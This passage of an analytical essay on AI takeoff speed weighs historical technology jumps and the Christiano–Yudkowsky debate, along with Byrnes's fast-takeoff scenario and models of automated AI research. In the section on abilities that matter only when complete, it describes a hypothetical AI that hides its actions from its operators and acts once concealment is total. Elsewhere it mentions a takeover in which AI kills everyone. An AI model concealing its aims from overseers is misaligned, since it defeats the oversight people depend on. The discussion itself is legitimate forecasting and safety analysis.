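The base rate depends on which technologies are counted. Sempere's list comes closest to covering all technologies, but it's an odd basis for judging AI because it includes products as unlike AI as portable gas stoves.

Software seems a closer match, and the chess record suggests that it improves smoothly. AI Impacts also considers whether AI might be special because one finished system can be copied onto many machines at once, but replies that this is true of any program. A new audio player can spread everywhere within days, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. This is a good answer as long as a slightly worse program already exists, which is what the two camps disagree about.

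The third candidate is the small class of inventions based on a new principle. It includes about six of AI Impacts' ten large robust events: the two telegraph cables, the transatlantic flight, the missile, nuclear weapons and the superconductor. The other four were mostly bigger or longer versions of familiar things. But that count includes only the new principles that caused jumps. Penicillin caused no jump in syphilis deaths, and optical fibre caused none in telecommunications. Grace guessed that the twentieth century had about 70 advances in basic science as important as high-temperature superconductivity. Only that discovery and nuclear fission clearly led to events on her list, although many of the 70 gave nobody a new ability, and AI Impacts checked very few of them.

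People dispute whether AI belongs in this class. One commenter's impression was that Yudkowsky considers general intelligence different in kind from what neural networks do, so finding it would be like finding new physics. Someone who thinks today's networks are already on the way there would compare AI to software instead. People who disagree about the class are therefore mostly repeating their original disagreement about AI. The LessWrong story *Uncontrollable super powerful explosives* warns against using hindsight to settle it. Its characters argue about whether a superweapon is possible, and the story asks readers to judge the arguments without using their knowledge that nuclear weapons exist.

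The Manhattan Project, which produced the nuclear jump, was presumably a sharp increase in spending on explosives research, and AI has less room for such an increase. A commenter on Sempere's survey estimated that a secret American AI project on the same scale would cost about $1 trillion, at a time when the leading AI projects cost about $100 million. That is a ten-thousandfold increase, but training computation was then growing fast enough to increase that much in slightly under four years. Even if budgets grow only fourfold a year, they would increase that much in less than seven years. The leading developers now spend far more, so the jump that money alone could produce is smaller.

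Another difference is how much theory the builders had. A commenter on the gradualism conversation notes that Thomas Savery built a commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory behind it, and that engineers improved steam engines slowly by trial and error. Nuclear physicists, by contrast, could calculate roughly what a bomb would do before anyone had built one. The commenter goes too far in calling the first bombs close to the physical optimum, since by Grace's figures the best explosive was about a thousand times more powerful by 1960. AI researchers are closer to Savery's position, because they still find out what a new model can do mainly by training and testing it. A theory that let them calculate a system's abilities from its design would make the bomb a much better comparison.

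## What the record implies for the speed of AI takeoff

Base rates don't settle how fast AI takeoff will be, because people disagree about which technologies AI resembles. Christiano and Yudkowsky explain why progress should be smooth or jumpy, and parts of their explanations can be tested against past changes of method. They argued about this in two written conversations in September 2021. The transcript of the first, by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), opens with Yudkowsky's running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay. Cotra joined the second, which is transcribed in the one by Christiano and colleagues.

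### Christiano's argument

The case that Christiano makes in *Takeoff speeds* rests on three premises:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI will have nearly as much effect on economic growth and military power.
3. People will see powerful AI coming and invest heavily, so they will build and use the worse version as soon as they can.

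If all three hold, the effects of AI build up over years, and growth passes through roughly 30% a year on its way from 3% to anything much higher. Christiano also argues from investment. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would have earned enormous profits in those six months.

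Past changes of method support the first premise if a slightly worse system means one with nearly the same parts. AlexNet used an idea from the 1980s, and AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search method that Go programmers already used. Yudkowsky accepts this, and guarantees that after any fast takeoff, people will be able to point to earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one. But he denies that the second premise follows, because an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have 95% of the ability. He thinks AlphaGo is an example, since it added little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in Go.

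DeepMind's own tests partly support his view. Without its policy network, single-machine AlphaGo lost 813 rating points, or about four years of progress at the old rate. This probably overstates the value of one idea, because a team that had never had the network would have tuned the rest of the program to compensate. Still, two programs that share most of their parts can differ in strength by years of progress.

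The second premise is about effects on the world, and the record contains little evidence about those. Go, image recognition and protein structure prediction all have scores from before and after a change of method, but none of these changes had a visible effect on world economic growth. The third premise is easier to check, because language models have attracted the kind of investment that Christiano expected.

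### Innovations and industries

In 2021 Christiano explained past jumps by distinguishing innovations from industries. An innovation usually starts out too crude to matter much, so few people work on it and one clever team can leap ahead. As it becomes useful, it attracts money and people. Each new idea then makes up a smaller part of the total improvement, so progress becomes smoother. He expected AI to develop like computers, cars, solar panels and genome sequencing. He roughly estimated that the world was spending $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computer hardware research, and guessed that this would reach trillions before AI transformed the economy. A newcomer to a field with that much investment couldn't leap ahead as DeepMind did in Go.

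Go fits the first half of this picture well, since few people had worked on it and progress jumped roughly eight to ten years ahead of its trend. Language models partly fit the second half. When reasoning models arrived in a crowded field, the best scores on Epoch's index jumped by an amount equal to at most a year or two of earlier progress. But the rate of progress then nearly doubled, and there is no particular reason to expect that if progress is an average of many small ideas.

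One of Christiano's examples also looks weaker now. He guessed that LSTMs, with continued small improvements, would need about three times as much computation as transformers to match them at language. Gundlach and colleagues later found a wider gap, which grew with scale. Their LSTMs may have lacked some of the improvements he had in mind, but a single design change seems to have helped far more than he thought. He could still argue that the biggest ideas come while a field is small, since the transformer dates from 2017, before the largest investments.

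The conversations contain one good test of Christiano's view in a heavily funded field. OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes computer code. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano called it almost useless and predicted that a succession of slightly less bad coding assistants would speed up programming very significantly before any takeoff. His prediction has held up well. METR's time horizons, which mostly concern software tasks, rose from minutes to hours over a long series of models.

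### Abilities that matter only when complete

Yudkowsky's reply can also be set out in three premises:

1. Some abilities have little effect until they are complete, so an AI that falls slightly short can matter far less.
2. World output is smooth because so many bottlenecks hold it in place, so its smoothness is poor evidence about technology.
3. People usually find the smooth trend line afterwards, so its existence doesn't mean that anyone could have used it to see what was coming.

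He therefore expects the economy to look normal until very late. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI kills everyone within seconds, and the economy never goes through a period of 3,000% growth.

His most important example is an AI that wants to act without its operators noticing. If it can hide only 95% of what its actions mean, it does nothing because it expects to get caught. A slight increase in ability, enough to hide everything, completely changes its behaviour, and it acts. Self-driving cars are a more ordinary example. In 2021 he considered a car that could handle 99% of road situations almost worthless economically, though a new city with no other cars on its roads could have made good use of it. He also asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

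Some thresholds of usefulness are evidently real, but the Amazon example is weak evidence for them. Customers flock to the leading shop, so a rival that is nearly as good may end up with almost no sales, even while online shopping as a whole grows gradually. The cars are better evidence, and so is the membrane protein whose structure Lupas and colleagues solved using AlphaFold 2's prediction, when its rivals' predictions were poor starting points.

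No change of method so far has involved an ability like complete concealment, so neither smooth scores from language models nor a jump in Go can settle whether there is a threshold that no model has reached. Evidence about such a threshold would have to come from studying the ability itself, for example by testing how much successive models can hide.

### The Wright Flyer

The first aeroplane seems to support both men, because powered flight arrived abruptly but its effects built up over years. Yudkowsky points out that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before the Flyer of 1903 were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Christiano answers that the Flyer had to get much better before it was important, and that aviation became more like an industry as it improved. He thinks the need for so much improvement also explains why so few people had been working on flight. The first non-stop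 flight across the Atlantic came 16 years after the Flyer.

The disagreement about AI is largely about how long it will take to get from a first working system to large effects on the world. Factories had to build every aeroplane, whereas a developer can copy a working AI onto all the suitable chips it has. Yudkowsky also expects the first AGI to be a research prototype much more advanced than anything on sale, which would leave little time for an industry to grow up around it. Christiano treats the atomic bomb as the most extreme jump that is plausible, and even that took years and tens of billions of dollars.

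After past changes of method, AI took months to years to make large gains on a task. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol five months after beating Fan Hui, a much weaker professional, and image-recognition programs took three years to get from AlexNet to the level of a practised human. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that AI would keep taking less time to get from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans. Christiano also expected this to take years, not decades, so a shortening interval wouldn't distinguish their views unless it fell to weeks.

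### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's case rests more on human evolution than on any machine. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Because natural selection adds genes slowly, he infers that a fairly small change to a chimp-like brain let it handle a vast range of new problems. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could eventually design nuclear power stations. AI developers may take another route, but he thinks human evolution proves that some designs gain a great deal of general ability from a small addition.

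Christiano replies that evolution wasn't trying to make chimps useful. It selects for survival and reproduction, and a trait that nobody is optimising can change very quickly once it happens to pay. Developers optimise AI for usefulness directly, so they should get some of it early. He adds a limit on how much the human case can prove. Let s be the probability that evolution's different aim would have produced such a gap even if intelligence is like other technologies. Then the gap can favour the view that intelligence is special by a factor of at most

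1 / s

If s is 25%, the factor is at most 4, and someone who gave that view a 20% chance beforehand should raise it to no more than 50%. If s is 2%, the factor could be 50, and the same person could go as high as 93%. Yudkowsky leans towards a low value because he distrusts theories that explain away the few contrary cases. Neither man gives a value for s, and we can't derive one from the past successes of learned methods.

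Yudkowsky and Christiano later discussed what had changed in the brain. Yudkowsky argued that if bigger brains simply made animals smarter, large dinosaurs should have reached human-level intelligence first, since extra brain tissue would have been a relatively small burden for them. Elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours but aren't smarter than us. He concluded that our ancestors must have had better algorithms. Christiano thought that size, or more of the changes already under way in primates, explained most of the difference between chimps and humans. Brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, and chimps were already exceptional among animals. Yudkowsky then accepted that his comparison with dinosaurs didn't require a major new algorithm after the human and chimp lineages split, although he still expected many smaller changes to brain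 circuitry in that period.

That concession helps Christiano's case, because it allows for important innovations at a low level of intelligence followed by a long period of scaling up. Cotra described Christiano's expectations for AI in the same terms. Language models have so far developed roughly this way. Google's PaLM passed a test of word meaning that GPT-3 had failed, mainly because it was larger. Yudkowsky suggested that if such models levelled off and needed a new architecture, this would favour the view that humans differ from chimps in kind. Reasoning models don't meet that condition, because they differ from earlier models mainly in their training.

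### Bottlenecks, and lines drawn afterwards

Yudkowsky's second premise is fairly convincing as a claim about economic output. World output combines more separate things than almost any other measure, and most goods pass through several stages, so speeding up one stage doesn't speed up the others. If an AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients get it only slightly sooner, because trials and approval cause nearly all of the delay. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also argues that world output is overrated as a measure of takeoff.

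Christiano and Cotra replied that housing and medicine, Yudkowsky's usual examples, aren't where explosive growth would begin. Companies can already use AI in chip design, software, manufacturing and logistics, where regulators interfere less. Yudkowsky granted that if all of chipmaking used much more AI and had no other bottleneck, chipmaking would play a larger part in a takeoff than he usually imagines.

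Benchmarks avoid much of this difficulty, since regulation doesn't slow a model's score. The smooth rise of Epoch's index is therefore better evidence about capability than a smooth rise in output would be, although an index can average away jumps in single skills. The index doesn't help predict when the effects will come.

Yudkowsky also doubts that investors would anticipate AI's effects smoothly. While he and Christiano were talking, share prices were swinging over the Chinese property company Evergrande's troubles, which Yudkowsky had read about weeks earlier. He saw no reason to expect better foresight about AI if asset markets with so many traders react late. Christiano noted that the market's latest fall was only 1.5%, after a drift of 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said he meant the wider swings closer to Evergrande.

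His third premise, about hindsight, is well illustrated by a forecast from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations a second. He extended the trend in computing power and projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky thinks the trend held but the conclusions about AI failed because they left out the algorithms. Christiano and Cotra read Moravec's book as pointing to 2030. The same smooth trend thus produced two dates twenty years apart, and a reader today can pick the one that looks better.

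Christiano's answer is to make predictions beforehand. He offered to bet on almost any quantity, from the size of industries to benchmark scores. Yudkowsky said he couldn't have named Go in 2015 as the trend about to break, so he would need a portfolio of trends and a price for insurance against upward surprises. They never agreed on a portfolio, and the Olympiad bet is a weak substitute. A portfolio would be a fair test if both sides fixed the trends and the method of extending them in advance. Registered AI forecasts were too low much more often than too high, which somewhat favors Yudkowsky's view, but many of those forecasters had discounted a trend instead of extending it.

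### A possible successor to language models

These implications change if language models aren't the technology that takes off. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) takes seriously a scenario in which a small team uses very little computing power to build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Many of his colleagues consider this scenario refuted.

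His argument starts from the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout and starts from random settings. That algorithm must be simple enough to fit in our rather small genome, yet people invented farming, science and computers without any change to the brain's design. He thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. This quickly takes them to the level of existing human knowledge, but it is unclear how they would get far beyond it. He infers that there is a simpler and much more powerful method that no one has discovered yet. He guesses that it could reach human level at human speed on roughly one gaming graphics card, even during training.

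Sceptics of such claims usually reply that somebody would already have found a method this valuable. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare where the potential profits are extreme, but lists ideas that could have come years earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. The history of image recognition partly supports him, since convolutional networks were public knowledge for decades before anyone had the data and processors to show what they could do. But it also implies that a promising method can be visible long before it outperforms its rivals, whereas Byrnes's method would have to stay obscure until shortly before it produced superintelligence.

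His claim about imitation has held up less well, because reasoning models also learn from problems whose answers a computer can check. Their abilities may still have a limit, but copying human text no longer explains everything they can do. The evidence from other designs is ambiguous, since several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well without clearly beating it. This could mean that scale matters more than design, or that all of them share the same limitation.

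A new way of learning would probably also work badly before it worked well. In chess, Giraffe's weak play gave specialists two years' warning of AlphaZero. If AI built from language models does much of the research that leads to the new method, the world will also have changed a lot before the method arrives, as Christiano expects.

AlphaGo Zero's three-day rise from random play is probably the closest precedent for the speed that Byrnes describes. But AlphaGo Zero improved fairly little on the best earlier Go program, AlphaGo Master. Byrnes's scenario would need a similarly fast rise in a field that has no strong system yet, or a rise that ends far above the best existing system.

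### Whether heavy spending would soften the change

Today's spending makes a better method harder to overlook, because more people are searching and more of them can afford large experiments. But it also pays for strong language models, which a new method would have to beat before it could set a record, as neural networks had to beat good conventional engines in chess.

On the other hand, the money has bought an enormous stock of chips. Suppose researchers first get a new method to work with a millionth of the computation in the largest training runs. If budgets grow fourfold a year, a field that had to build up its chips from there would need

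ln(1,000,000) / ln(4) = 10 years

to reach the largest scale. A company that already owns the chips could try it within months. Much of the gradual progress in language models came from growing budgets, and a successor might not have to wait for them.

In practice the transfer would probably be slower than that. Christiano noted in 2021 that adding layers to a language model eventually fails unless its developers also fix how it normalises the values passed between layers, and that such problems show up only at large scale. A new method would presumably have problems of its own, and software written for transformers might not suit it. If the method needed only one graphics card, as Byrnes suggests, the first version would avoid most of these problems, but the company could run a huge number of copies almost immediately.

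The timing of the discovery therefore matters. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is likelier if AGI comes soon than if it comes late. One reason would be that fewer chips will exist if it comes soon. Heavy spending seems to make a much better method less likely to stay undiscovered for long, but to make the jump larger if one does. Spending helps most with finding such a method early if some of it goes to methods other than the leading one, since researchers who are all refining language models aren't looking for a replacement.

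### Fast takeoff without a jump

A takeoff could also be very fast with no new method and no break in the trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls this kind of growth "continuous, but fast". Its example is world output over the past 10,000 years, which fits a single hyperbola even though the industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia.

In AI, the usual mechanism is automated research. In Tom Davidson's model, capability comes mainly from computing power and efficient algorithms, and AI takes over research step by step. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that early systems such as Codex speed up research a little, later ones help more, and nearly human-level systems do the vast majority of the work. As a result, the first stages take slightly less time than a simple forecast would suggest, and the last stages take much less.

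In a simplified model, if AI does a share x of research work instantly and people put all their effort into the rest, research goes 1 / (1 − x) times as fast as before.

| Share of work done by AI | Speed of research | Time for a year of old progress |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 9.6 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 6 months |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.4 months |
| 90% | 10 times | 5 weeks |
| 99% | 100 times | 4 days |

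In theory, automating the first 50% of research doubles its speed, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies its speed by ten. Real research would speed up less, because experiments need chips as well as ideas and because discoveries get harder to find. But the gains would still grow as automation approached 100%, even without any sudden improvement in the AI.

Christiano describes a similar curve. If AI can fully replace researchers, he expects capability to keep doubling about once a year until AI contributes more to progress than people do. The next doubling would then take six months, the one after that three, and so on. Six of these faster doublings would take less than a year and raise capability 64-fold. At the old rate, that rise would have taken six years, so it would come only about five years early, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' cut-offs. Christiano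 considers this version, in which AI has no earlier effect on the physical economy, unlikely but coherent. He thinks it more likely that people and AI together would outpace AI alone for a while.

Yudkowsky objects that feedback has a threshold of its own. In a nuclear pile, each neutron releases k more on average. A burst of neutrons dies away if k is 0.999, but if k is 1.001, one neutron becomes about 22,000 after 10,000 generations. So an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or an hour, before one that is great at it.

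The same arithmetic is somewhat reassuring, though, because a pile's activity rises before the reaction can sustain itself. With a steady outside source of neutrons, the pile settles at 1 / (1 − k) times the activity the source alone would produce, which is ten times as much when k is 0.9. Human researchers correspond to the outside source. If k climbs by 0.1 a year, AI research will speed up noticeably for years before it can sustain itself, but if k goes from 0.5 to 1 in a month, there will be almost no warning. Much of the dispute about self-improvement is over how fast k will rise.

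Cotra got Christiano and Yudkowsky to put this in terms of time. They agreed that an AI able to reach superintelligence alone in two years would come before one that needed only two hours. Christiano guessed that the time required would halve about once a year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so on his view the slower system would appear about 13 years before the faster one and reach superintelligence long before the faster one existed. For the faster system to appear before the slower one finished, the time would have to halve at least every eight weeks or so. Yudkowsky thinks something like that could happen, because he expects a critical range in which self-improvement goes from hopeless to very quick.

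The record of method changes can't settle this, since people designed each new system in it. METR offers much more relevant evidence. It found that Anthropic's scores on the company's own index have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of help from AI. If all of that speed-up came from AI's feedback on research, k would be about 0.47, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would put it between 0.33 and 0.64. This estimate is crude, because AI was already helping before October 2025 and the index belongs to the company. It suggests that the feedback is already strong but doesn't yet sustain itself. Finding out how fast k is rising would take the same measurement repeated over several years.

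Even on his own view, Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day started using it. The AI would have kept improving in the meantime, so all of its effect on research would arrive at once.
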